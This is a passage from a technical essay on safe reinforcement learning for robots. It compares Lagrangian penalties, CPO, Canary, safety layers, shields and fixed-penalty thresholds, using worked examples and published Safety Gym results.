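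Yet the sequence of policies does what the designer wants. When the robot has neglected a region, that region's multiplier rises until going there and staying is the best choice. Once the robot has spent enough time there, the multiplier falls and the robot moves on. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if the robot keeps acting on the current multipliers while the algorithm keeps updating them, its behaviour meets every requirement in the long run with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most

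$$\frac{\eta B^2}{2}$$

where B is the largest amount by which a single reward can differ from its required average. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare and that the measured rewards give unbiased estimates of the true averages.

They therefore keep the multipliers running after training. The algorithm treats the multipliers as part of the state, alongside the robot's position, and trains one policy to respond well to any combination of the two. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state. Once the robot is at work, the algorithm updates the multipliers at regular intervals based on what the robot has just done. The multipliers therefore track which requirement is falling behind, and the trained policy adjusts the robot's behavior in response.

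In the warehouse, this would make the robot alternate between A and B instead of choosing at random. An operator who dislikes random choices might prefer this because every decision can be explained. For example, the robot took the safe route today because it used up its allowance yesterday. Every other crossing would still expose the worker in the corner to 20 unsafe steps.

State augmentation also does not settle the claim about training. The policy has to learn how to act at every multiplier, including low ones, where the best behaviour is to ignore the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also start the multipliers at zero when they deploy the trained robot. With that starting value, the warehouse robot would repeat its eleven unsafe crossings after training, unless the designer started the multiplier near 0.3.

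Other methods instead add the agent's accumulated cost to the state. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), *Saute RL* makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds its cost limit, so it aims for policies that almost never break the limit rather than policies that meet it on average. On the car task, Saute RL's average cost during training was 0.2, versus 16.7 for the plain Lagrangian method. The 2026 paper replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which allows it to prove bounds on both the lost reward and the total violation.

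### What happened in Safety Gym

In a 2019 paper, Ray and colleagues tested the plain Lagrangian method on 18 simulated tasks. Each of three robots had three jobs (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box), and each job had one version with some hazards and another with many. The robots were Point, which moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. The layout of the hazards changed at the start of every episode so that an agent could not memorise a safe path. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per task and a cost limit of 25 per episode.

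The researchers started from two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, both of which limit how far the policy can change in one update. They trained each with no penalty and with a Lagrangian multiplier. They also tested CPO, which calculates its multiplier from scratch at every update. To combine results from different tasks, they divided each figure by the corresponding figure for PPO without a penalty. In the table, violation is the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit.

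| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Both Lagrangian agents finished training close to the cost limit, exceeding it by less than 3% as much as PPO did. During training, they incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost. CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian agents but exceeded the limit by a wide margin, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. Two years earlier, Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO kept to its limits better than the Lagrangian method, so the ranking of constrained algorithms can depend on the tasks. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warn that none of the results shows the best an algorithm can do.

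The Lagrangian agents were safer but lost two thirds or more of the return. Some loss is unavoidable, since an agent that goes around hazards reaches fewer goals than one that drives through them. But nobody knows the best return possible within the limit on these tasks, so the table can't show how much of the loss is due to the constraint and how much to the algorithms' shortcomings. It also can't show whether an adjustable multiplier beats a well-chosen fixed weight, because no agent in the comparison had a fixed penalty. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of training runs and let the designer of the fixed penalty use some of them to tune it.

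The algorithms' shortcomings are easier to see with Doggo. The agents trained with a multiplier were nearly safe but accomplished almost nothing, with returns of 0.0 for PPO and 0.054 for TRPO. CPO earned 0.552 but went further over the limit than PPO with no penalty. Plain PPO and TRPO both taught Doggo to walk, and the agents with a multiplier could handle some of the hazards with the simpler Point robot. The difficulty lay in learning to walk and be careful at the same time.

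Doggo most likely failed for the same reason as the ants trained with a heavy fixed penalty. Even random movements carry Doggo into hazards, so the multiplier may rise before the robot has learned to earn any reward. After that, the robot would do better by hardly moving. Unlike a fixed penalty, the multiplier can fall again, but only while the cost is under the limit, and by then the agent may have stopped exploring. The failure is not inevitable, since Stooke and colleagues got good returns from Doggo a year later, though with limits of 50 or more and a different type of network.

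Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* that enforcing the full constraint from the start makes agents too cautious and traps them in poor policies. A robot made to avoid obstacles too early may settle for a long detour, while one that first finds the direct path can then learn to avoid the obstacles along it. Their algorithm, a modified CPO, gives the agent an extra safety budget early in training and shrinks it towards zero by the end. The extra budget loosens the constraint mostly for updates that steer the agent away from unsafe situations, while riskier updates face a tighter constraint.

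Xu and colleagues report higher returns than earlier methods under the same final limit, in Safety Gym and a similar set of tasks. The trade-off is sensible in a simulator, but on a factory floor the looser early limit would allow the robot to do more harm when it is least skilled.

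## What does it take to stay within the limit at every stage of learning?

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors. People are working behind one of them, and the robot will hurt somebody if it picks that door, but it has no information about which one it is. If the robot goes left with probability p, its chance of hurting somebody is p when the people are on the left and 1 − p when they are on the right. At least one of those numbers is a half or more, so no algorithm can guarantee a chance of harm below 50% in both cases. If there are ten doors and only one is safe, no algorithm can guarantee a chance below 90%.

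The delivery robot had its first accident because it learned only from its rewards. But with the two doors, even a method that knows exactly how bad it is to hurt somebody can't learn which door the robot can use without risking harm. The robot could avoid the harm by standing still, but then it would never find out. Dalal and colleagues likewise say that an agent with a random starting policy and no prior knowledge can't keep every state safe early in training.

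Methods that keep an agent within the limit while it explores start from prior knowledge, such as a policy that is already safe, records of past operation, or a rule about which actions are acceptable. How much knowledge they need depends on how strict the guarantee is. A limit on expected cost allows small risks, while a ban on ever entering a dangerous state does not.

### Small steps from a safe start

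CPO, the algorithm Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has comparatively modest requirements. It needs a starting policy that meets the limit if it is to stay near the limit from the start. For a robot, a policy of barely moving is often enough. CPO then changes the policy slightly at each update and predicts how much harm the new policy will cause before running it.

The prediction uses data from the current policy, π_k:

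$$\tilde{J}_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]$$

Costs are discounted by a factor of γ per step. A_c(s,a) is the cost advantage, the extra future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The formula, which researchers call a surrogate, uses actions from the new policy but states from the old one, so it does not account for how the new policy changes which states the agent visits.

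Suppose a robot turns into a loading bay on 10% of its trips and races around on 10% of those visits, taking 100 unsafe steps each time. Ignoring discounting, it takes an average of 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 unsafe step per trip. A new policy would raise both probabilities to 20%. The surrogate adds one unsafe step for the extra visits and one for the extra racing, so it predicts an average of 3. The true average is 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4, because the robot also races more often on the extra visits. If the limit is 3, the new policy appears to meet it but exceeds it by a third.

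The error shrinks quickly as the change gets smaller. If both probabilities rise only to 11%, the surrogate predicts 1.2 and the true cost is 1.21. CPO therefore considers only policies in a trust region around the current one. The KL divergence between the new and current policies, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, must average at most δ over visited states. With δ = 0.01, the new policy can shift at most about 7% of its probability from some actions to others, averaged over those states.

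Within the trust region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. For a neural network it simplifies the problem further. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g the slope of the return with respect to them, b the slope of the cost, and H a matrix that describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy. CPO solves

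$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

When the problem has a solution, it takes the form

$$x = \frac{1}{m}\,H^{-1}\big(g - \lambda_k b\big)$$

where m sets the length of the step. This is a step towards higher return minus λ_k times cost, so CPO uses a penalty weight too. But it calculates the weight from scratch at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method accumulates it from past violations.

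Suppose a policy has two parameters, speed and steering precision, and its cost is exactly at the limit. An extra unit of speed adds 2 to the return and 1 to the cost, while an extra unit of precision adds 1 to the return and nothing to the cost, so g = (2, 1) and b = (1, 0). If H treats both parameters alike, the step must satisfy b · (g − λ_k b) = 0 to keep the cost at the limit, which gives λ_k = 2. The step then has direction g − 2b = (0, 1), so CPO improves steering precision and leaves speed unchanged. If the agent later discovers a skill that makes an extra unit of speed add 5 to the return instead of 2, λ_k becomes 5 at the next update. Under the Lagrangian method, the ants that learned to run had to break the limit repeatedly before their multiplier rose enough.

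Because the slopes are approximations, CPO checks each proposed step against the surrogate and shortens it until the predicted cost is acceptable. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region is predicted to meet it, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. An agent that starts with an unsafe policy can therefore get within the limit, but it has to run a series of unsafe policies first.

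### How far over the limit can an update go?

Achiam and colleagues prove that, if CPO solves an update exactly, the next policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε is the largest change, in any state, in expected future cost from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old one. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. It appears twice because a small change in behaviour can lead the agent into new states at any of those steps, and the agent can then incur costs for that many steps.

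With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows an excess of about 1,400ε. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even for a robot that acts unsafely at every step. Once ε reaches about 0.07, the bound therefore allows more cost than the worst possible policy could incur. This happens if, in even one state, the new policy raises the chance of a single extra unsafe step by 8 percentage points.

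Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that never breaks the limit. It adds a worst-case allowance for error to the predicted cost, and the allowance grows with the distance between the old and new policies. They don't use this version because its steps would be too small for the agent to learn at a useful speed. Suppose the policy is 5 below the limit, ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. Even if the surrogate predicts no rise in cost, the KL divergence can be at most about 0.0000005, which is 20,000 times smaller than a typical trust region of 0.01.

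In the 2017 experiments, CPO did far better than its bound guarantees. The researchers trained a point-like robot, an ant and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. They also trained the point-like robot and the ant to collect apples while avoiding bombs. In every task, the level of harm settled close to the limit.

In most of these tasks, CPO was helped by a stricter constraint, which limited the true cost plus an estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. The added estimate provides a safety margin and gives the agent earlier warning. Most of the published curves show this sum rather than the true cost alone. In a separate comparison, CPO nearly met the true limit without the margin, and adding the margin removed almost all of the remaining error.

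Two years later, CPO ended well over the limit in Safety Gym. The same theorem covers both sets of experiments, so a designer can't use it to predict which result to expect. Wachi and colleagues say CPO has no theoretical safety guarantee during or after training. Achiam and colleagues say it guarantees near-satisfaction of the limit at each update, which is correct if an excess of 1,400ε counts as near.

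### Limiting the number of bad runs

CPO's limit applies to an average, so a policy can meet it even if some of its runs go badly wrong. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limit the probability of a bad run. A designer might require, for example, that no more than 2% of runs have a total cost above 100.

CPO can express this requirement if each run has a cost of 1 when it exceeds 100 and 0 otherwise, with a limit of 0.02. But then it has very little to learn from. In a batch of 100 runs by a policy exactly at the limit, there are two bad runs on average, and about 13% of batches have none at all. Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, instead uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which it can estimate from every run. Cantelli's inequality states that, for a threshold ℓ above the mean,

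$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge \ell) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}$$

For the right-hand side to be at most 2%, (ℓ − μ)² must be at least 49σ², so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. With a threshold of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the average can be at most 30. If costs followed a bell curve, two standard deviations would be almost enough, but Cantelli's inequality requires a larger margin because it holds for any distribution.

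Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with CPO on three tasks, with 30 training runs for each. They counted a training run as safe if no more than 2% of its episodes exceeded the threshold during the second half of training.

| Task | Episodes over the threshold, CPO / Canary | Safe training runs, CPO / Canary | Return, CPO / Canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a limited battery | 3.0% / 0.2% | 0% / 100% | 203 / 81 |
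| Robot among hazards | 6.0% / 1.1% | 0% / 87% | 12.1 / 4.0 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 4.1% / 1.6% | 7% / 87% | 0.96 / 0.67 |

Canary was much safer than CPO but earned only a third to 70% of its return. The results also depend on the wide margin built into Cantelli's inequality. In the first two tasks, all of Canary's agents broke the seven-standard-deviation rule, with typical margins of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations. Most still met the 2% requirement because the rule is stricter than most distributions require. The extra caution was still useful because bad episodes were far more common than a bell curve would predict. Under a bell curve, these margins would mean about one bad episode in a billion for the ant and one in ten million for the robot. The real rates were about two million times higher for the ant and 30,000 times higher for the robot.

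The count leaves out the first half of training, so none of this shows that Canary is safe from the start. Canary has a worst-case bound like CPO's, with the same (1 − γ)² in the denominator. But Tangri and Calliess did not discount costs in these experiments, so γ was 1 and the bound was infinite. They acknowledge that neither bound accounts for errors in estimating costs from a limited number of runs.

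### Exploring with a safe policy in hand

An agent can stay within a limit on expected cost from its first episode if it starts with a policy whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the limit. It also has to be pessimistic about cost and optimistic about reward. For each unknown quantity, it keeps a range of plausible values that narrows with experience. It rules out any policy whose highest plausible cost is over the limit, then picks the remaining policy with the highest plausible return.

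Suppose the warehouse robot knows that route A, round the edge, has no unsafe steps and a return of 2. It knows almost nothing about route B, except that a crossing takes at most 100 steps and has a return of at most 10. The limit is an average of 10 unsafe steps per crossing. Before its first trip along B, the robot has to assume that every step there is unsafe. It can still explore B within the limit by taking it on only one crossing in ten, because the expected number of unsafe steps per crossing is then at most 0.1 × 100 = 10.

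As the robot gathers experience of route B, it can take it more often. The figures below assume that its crossings by B have averaged 20 unsafe steps, which is the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to bound an unknown average, gives the highest plausible average number of unsafe steps with 99% confidence.

| Crossings by B so far | Highest plausible cost of B | Largest permitted share of B | Actual average return |
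|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 35.2 | 28% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 24.8 | 40% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 21.5 | 46% | 4.8 |

The share approaches 50%, which is the constrained optimum, and the robot's policy never breaks the limit. Under the Lagrangian method, the same robot broke the limit on its first eleven crossings. To stay safe, the optimistic-pessimistic robot starts slowly, earning little more than route A offers until it has learned about B. A real algorithm would have to be somewhat more cautious than the one in the table, because it repeats the check many times and each check has a small chance of error.

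The robot keeps learning because it is optimistic about reward. If it also assumed the worst about the reward on route B, it would expect to earn nothing there and would never leave route A.

The robot also needs room to spare under the limit. If route A had 9 unsafe steps, the robot could take route B on only about one crossing in 91, so learning would be more than eight times slower at first. If route A had 10, the robot could never try B, even if B were perfectly safe.

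The guarantee holds only with high probability, because a range of plausible values occasionally misses the true one. It also covers only the average, so it doesn't protect the worker in the corner when the robot takes route B.

Wachi and colleagues list many algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected cost. They mark only DOPE ("doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration") as safe during training. Several others have guarantees that apply only after learning has converged, including one whose 2022 paper has a title that refers to zero constraint violation. Plausible ranges are easy to calculate for a robot with a few routes, but much harder for a neural network that drives by camera, because it rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

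### Correcting one action at a time

The worker in the corner might want a guarantee that there will be no unsafe steps. In principle, a very low limit on expected cost comes close. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of them, so a limit of 0.02 expected unsafe steps per run means that at most 2% of runs contain any. In practice, an agent with a limit near zero often either stops improving or exceeds the limit, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023).

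The alternative is to check each action before the agent takes it. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer does this with a simple model of what happens in the next step. Let z(s) be a physical quantity that must stay below a threshold Z, such as a temperature or a position relative to a wall. The model assumes that an action a changes this quantity in proportion to its size:

$$z(s') \approx z(s) + h(s)^\top a$$

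A small neural network learns h(s), which states how sensitive the quantity is to each part of the action. If the policy proposes an action u, the safety layer looks for the closest action that respects the threshold:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - u\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z(s) + h(s)^\top a \le Z$$

To solve this, attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to a to zero. That gives a = u − λh(s). If the proposed action is unsafe, the corrected one should land exactly on the threshold. Substituting it into the constraint and solving for λ gives

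$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{z(s) + h(s)^\top u - Z}{h(s)^\top h(s)}\right), \qquad a = u - \lambda\,h(s)$$

The maximum covers the case where the proposed action is already safe, so the layer leaves it unchanged. This λ is a kind of penalty weight, but it applies to a single action, and the layer calculates it directly.

Suppose a robot is at position 0.85 and must not go beyond 0.9, where a wall begins. Its action has two parts, a speed towards the wall and a speed along it, and each unit of speed towards the wall moves it 0.1. So h = (0.1, 0). If the policy outputs (0.8, 0.3), the robot will reach 0.93 without a correction. The formula gives λ = 0.03/0.01 = 3, and the corrected action is (0.8 − 3 × 0.1, 0.3) = (0.5, 0.3). The robot stops exactly at 0.9, and its speed along the wall is unchanged.

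The formula assumes that at most one constraint requires a correction at any moment. Suppose the robot is also near a second wall, at position 0.88 in the other direction, with the same threshold of 0.9. Its speed of 0.3 would take it to 0.91. The multiplier for this wall is 1, which is smaller than the first wall's, so the layer corrects only for the first wall and lets the robot go 0.01 beyond the second threshold. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners, probably in part because they set their thresholds a little inside the real boundaries (at 0.9 instead of 1 for the ball). For systems where several constraints often require correction at once, they suggest combining them into one or solving the full problem numerically.

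The threshold also needs a margin because the layer checks only one step ahead. A moving spaceship can't stop at once, so the correction has to begin before the ship reaches the wall. Dalal and colleagues accept that this kind of correction might be impossible in general, since some actions have consequences much later. They expect it to work for physical systems whose dangers develop gradually, such as cooling equipment.

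### What the safety layer has to learn first

The layer can't correct anything until it has learned h(s). To learn it, Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 episodes of random actions, which could have involved up to 1,000 violations per task.

An operator with existing records may be able to avoid this, but Dalal and colleagues conclude that the data has to be exploratory. When they tried data from episodes in which the agent repeated one random action throughout, the model made more accurate predictions, but the resulting safety layer worked less well. Years of records from a careful operator might therefore be less useful than they seem, because such an operator seldom goes near the boundary or tries unusual actions there.

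Zhang and colleagues independently tested the safety layer on six tasks, comparing it with a Lagrangian method, an agent that ignored safety, and their own method, the Unrolling Safety Layer. The table shows the percentage of all training steps that were unsafe, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | No constraint | Safety layer | Lagrangian | Unrolling Safety Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
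| Balancing a pole | 20.0 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 1.8 |
| Drone following a path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
| Robot among hazards | 12.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.6 |
| Driving in traffic | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The safety layer made almost no difference for the drone, the pole and the robot arm. The ant was the only case where it did as well as the Lagrangian method, which doesn't check individual actions. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the linear model and the layer's restriction to the next step.

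Their choice of cost signal probably made both problems worse. To avoid designing a cost for each task, they gave every method a signal of 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. Dalal and colleagues built their layer for quantities that change smoothly as danger approaches, such as distance. A signal that jumps from 0 to 1 gives a one-step model no warning. The test therefore shows how much the layer depends on having a suitable quantity to measure, but not how well it works when it has one.

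The Unrolling Safety Layer replaces the one-step model with an estimate of the total future harm from each action. It first trains the policy with a penalty that applies only when this estimate is above a threshold, and then adjusts each proposed action in up to 20 small steps until the estimate is low enough. This takes about five times as much computing per action as an ordinary policy, but still allows 400 decisions a second. Because the agent has to learn the estimate from experience, it still took unsafe steps during training in every task.

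Checking single steps can also enforce a strict budget for a whole run. Wachi and colleagues show that a cap on total cost is equivalent to a cap on each step's cost that depends on the remaining budget. If a robot is allowed 10 units of cost per run and has used 7, its next step can add at most 3. Such a budget rules out the policy that has 50 unsafe steps in half its runs and none in the rest, but the robot still has to know the cost of its next step in advance.

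### Rules that apply from the first action

A designer who already knows which actions are dangerous can block them with what researchers call a shield. *Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests one, RLPD-GX, on Atari video games. The designer supplies a rule that labels every action in every state as permitted or forbidden. The policy can propose any action, but the shield replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted one. The agent learns from the action it actually took, and it considers only permitted actions when it estimates future rewards. Cai and colleagues prove that these estimates still converge.

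The shield works from the first action because the designer has supplied all the safety knowledge. The rule has to be correct, and it must never leave the agent without a permitted action. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. A rule that only forbids touching the wall would allow the car to keep its speed until it was 1 metre away, when it could no longer stop in time. A better rule permits an action only if the car could still stop before the wall afterwards.

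The states from which the car can still stop form a safe set. From any of them, at least one action, full braking, keeps the car in the set. If the designer has calculated the set correctly, the agent can act freely inside it, even at random, without ever hitting the wall. But the calculation depends on how hard the car can brake. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the car needs 20 metres to stop. A shield designed for a dry road would classify 12 metres as a safe distance, and from there the car would hit the wall at about 6 metres per second even if it braked at once.

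An agent can enlarge a safe set as it learns if it knows how sharply conditions can change from one place to the next. Suppose a planetary rover must avoid slopes steeper than 25 degrees, and its designer knows that the slope never changes by more than 2 degrees per metre. If the rover is on a slope of 15 degrees, all the ground within 5 metres must be safe. It can drive there, measure the slope again and extend the set further. It may never reach safe ground on the far side of a steep ridge, though, because it can't cross the ridge. It also has to avoid places that are safe but impossible to leave. An algorithm that Wachi and colleagues credit to Moldovan and Abbeel therefore requires the agent to be able to return to its starting point.

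Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) survey what such methods require in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. Some rely on equations that describe how the system moves, others on a simulator they can query, a learned model or, as with the rover, a limit on how fast things can change. Zhao and colleagues consider these assumptions impractical. Their algorithm, ASCPO, is designed to keep every step under a threshold with high probability, without requiring any knowledge of how the environment works.

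ASCPO tracks the highest cost of any single step so far and charges the agent only for the amount by which a new step exceeds it. If four steps cost 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the charges are 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. They add up to 0.6, the highest cost in the run. This turns a limit on the worst step into a limit on a total, which CPO's mathematics can handle. ASCPO then requires the average of this total plus k times its variance to stay below the threshold. If the variance is at least 1 and k is 7, at least 98% of runs stay below the threshold, by the same inequality that Canary uses.

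But ASCPO has to estimate the average and the variance from runs the agent has already made, so it can't protect anyone from the first policy of an agent that starts with no knowledge. Faced with the two doors, ASCPO would have an even chance of hurting somebody, like any other algorithm.

An agent can also learn from existing records without acting. Wachi and colleagues call such offline methods inherently safe during training. However, someone still had to collect the records, and several of the offline algorithms in their survey do not guarantee that the final policy is safe. An agent trained with one of these may first act dangerously after the operator deploys it.

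The table below sets out what each method needs and what it promises in return. Every guarantee depends on the assumptions beside it.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What it guarantees | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | A cost signal and a limit | Expected cost within the limit, for some versions | After convergence |
| CPO (2017) | A starting policy within the limit | Expected cost at most the limit plus a large allowance, if estimates are exact | First update |
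| Canary (2026) | A starting policy within its constraints | A similar allowance around its limit on bad runs, if estimates are exact and costs are discounted | First update |
| Optimistic-pessimistic methods, such as DOPE (2022) | A safe policy with room to spare, and reliable ranges for the unknowns | Expected cost within the limit, with high probability | First episode |
| ASCPO (2024) | No model of the environment | Every step under the threshold, with high probability | Once it has estimates from experience |
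| Safety layer (2018) | Exploratory data and a smooth quantity to measure | Every state safe, if the linear model is accurate and one step is enough warning | After collecting the data |
| Expanding safe set | A safe starting area and a limit on how fast conditions change | Every state safe, or safe with high probability if measurements are noisy | First action |
| Shield, such as RLPD-GX (2025) | A correct rule that always leaves a permitted action | Every action permitted | First action |

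## When is a fixed penalty enough?

Methods that keep an agent within its limit while it learns often need something the designer doesn't have, such as a safe starting policy or a correct rule about every action, whereas a fixed penalty needs only a number. For some safety requirements, the designer can find a number that works before training any agents. For others, a small change to the penalty makes the number far easier to choose.

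### When no harm is acceptable

Suppose the warehouse manager lowers the limit from 10 unsafe steps per crossing to 0. Only route A, round the edge, meets the new limit, and a fully trained robot takes it at any weight above 0.3. Under the limit of 10, too high a weight left the robot with a return of 2 instead of a possible 5. Under the limit of 0, no weight above 0.3 is too high, because route A has no unsafe steps to penalise. It scores 2 whether the weight is 0.31 or 31,000, while the other routes score less as the weight rises.

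The designer therefore only has to choose a large enough weight. Doubling the rewards raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, but a weight of 50 is still well above it, so a designer who had chosen that weight wouldn't need to know about the change. Ties also stop being a problem, because the constrained optimum no longer involves a random choice.

This reasoning fails if a tiny amount of harm can bring a disproportionate return. For example, the robot with finely adjustable speed has a best return of 2√c at harm c, so with a penalty weight of λ it chooses c = 1/λ². That is 0.01 at a weight of 10 and 0.0001 at a weight of 100. No finite weight brings it to zero, because a small enough amount of harm always adds more return than the penalty subtracts. A proof that some finite penalty is enough therefore has to assume, in some form, that harm comes in discrete amounts.

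### How high is high enough?

The upper bound on the weight that worked for a limit of 10 can't be used here because it divides by the distance between the limit and the safe route's cost, which is now zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) use the range of possible rewards to derive a different bound.

In their set-up, the designer lists the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. Some other states are not yet harmful but lead to harm whatever the agent does, such as a car being too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. Thomas and colleagues assume that the environment contains no randomness and that once harm is unavoidable, it occurs within H steps. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses P at every step from then on.

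An unsafe action can bring at most H steps at the highest reward, r_max, before the losses begin. After a safe action, the agent can stay safe forever and earn at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. If later steps count for less by a factor of γ each, the safe action is better whenever

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - P\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

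With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty P of 0.11 is enough if harm follows within 10 steps. If harm can take 100 steps, P has to exceed 1.73, and if it can take 500, P has to exceed 151. Discounting gives distant harm less weight, so the penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay.

A designer who knows the reward range and the longest delay can calculate a large enough penalty before training, which is an exception to Ray and colleagues' claim about the weight. In practice, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm estimates the reward range from the rewards it has seen so far, and they chose a delay of 10 steps after trying 5 and 10.

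In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result. They also assume that there is no randomness and that failure follows within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable. If the penalty is above some finite threshold, every policy that is optimal under it avoids failure whenever it can and earns as much as any safe policy could. Setting the penalty far above the threshold therefore doesn't make the optimal policy worse.

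One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it loses nothing. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per unit of time while it falls, and then breaks. For a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and an agent that discounts the future over about one unit of time, their formula shows that the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five, although the damage is the same.

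The threshold also depends on how the designer words the task. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range:

- With a reward of 1 for resting at the target position and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, they needed a penalty of 111, because the satellite could collect rewards on its way to failure.
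- With a cost for high speed and for using the thruster instead, they needed at least 136.

Engineers often make changes like the last two to help an agent learn. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs to their formula are often hard to obtain, and they offer it mainly as a guide to designing rewards.

### When outcomes depend on chance

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) allows for randomness. In its problems, each run ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and a safe policy is one that minimizes the chance of an unsafe ending. The penalty has to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by accepting more risk.

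Let D be the longest that any policy takes, on average, to finish a run. A riskier policy can then gain at most D(R_max − R_min) in reward, where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step. If policies that differ in risk always differ by a probability of at least C, the riskier one pays the penalty at least that much more often. A penalty is therefore large enough if it exceeds

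$$\frac{D\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})}{C}$$

Nangue Tasse and colleagues call this threshold the Minmax penalty. Suppose runs last at most 20 steps on average and rewards lie between −1 and 0. A penalty just above 200 is enough if risks differ by at least 10 percentage points, but the required penalty rises to 20,000 if they can differ by as little as 0.1 points.

The paper's definition of C should compare only policies that differ in risk, which is all the proof needs. The paper compares every pair, so two equally safe routes would make C zero and the formula useless. Its claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe is also too strong, because an agent that already earns more at the safe goal than in the unsafe state needs no penalty.

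D and C are hard to measure, so the algorithm uses the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent currently expects from any state. This estimate starts at zero and grows. The researchers tested it on a Safety Gym task modified so that touching a hazard ended the run. Averaged over ten training runs, agents with the Minmax penalty failed far less often than agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method at a cost limit of 0, but they collected less reward.

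This is a rare direct comparison that favours a penalty, but the algorithm was still adjusting that penalty during training. The Lagrangian method does much the same when the limit is 0, because the cost can never be below the limit and so the multiplier can never fall. Both methods raise the penalty during training, and the main difference is that the Lagrangian method raises it in response to accidents, while the Minmax estimate depends on how much the agent believes is at stake.

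Zero tolerance is also practical in fewer settings than it may seem. For a car on a public road, the only policy with no risk of a collision may be to stay parked, and a large enough penalty will lead the agent to choose that policy. Massiani and colleagues expect that penalising failure harms performance when random disturbances mean failure can't be ruled out, and they suggest a limit on risk instead. But once the limit is above zero, the problem of ties returns, as they show with an example.

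Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, but it fails as written. They call an action dangerous if it leads to harm with probability at least p, and they assume that such an action leads to harm within H steps with probability at least q. Their penalty formula works only if q is greater than p, yet they note that q cannot exceed p.

### What a sufficient penalty leaves out

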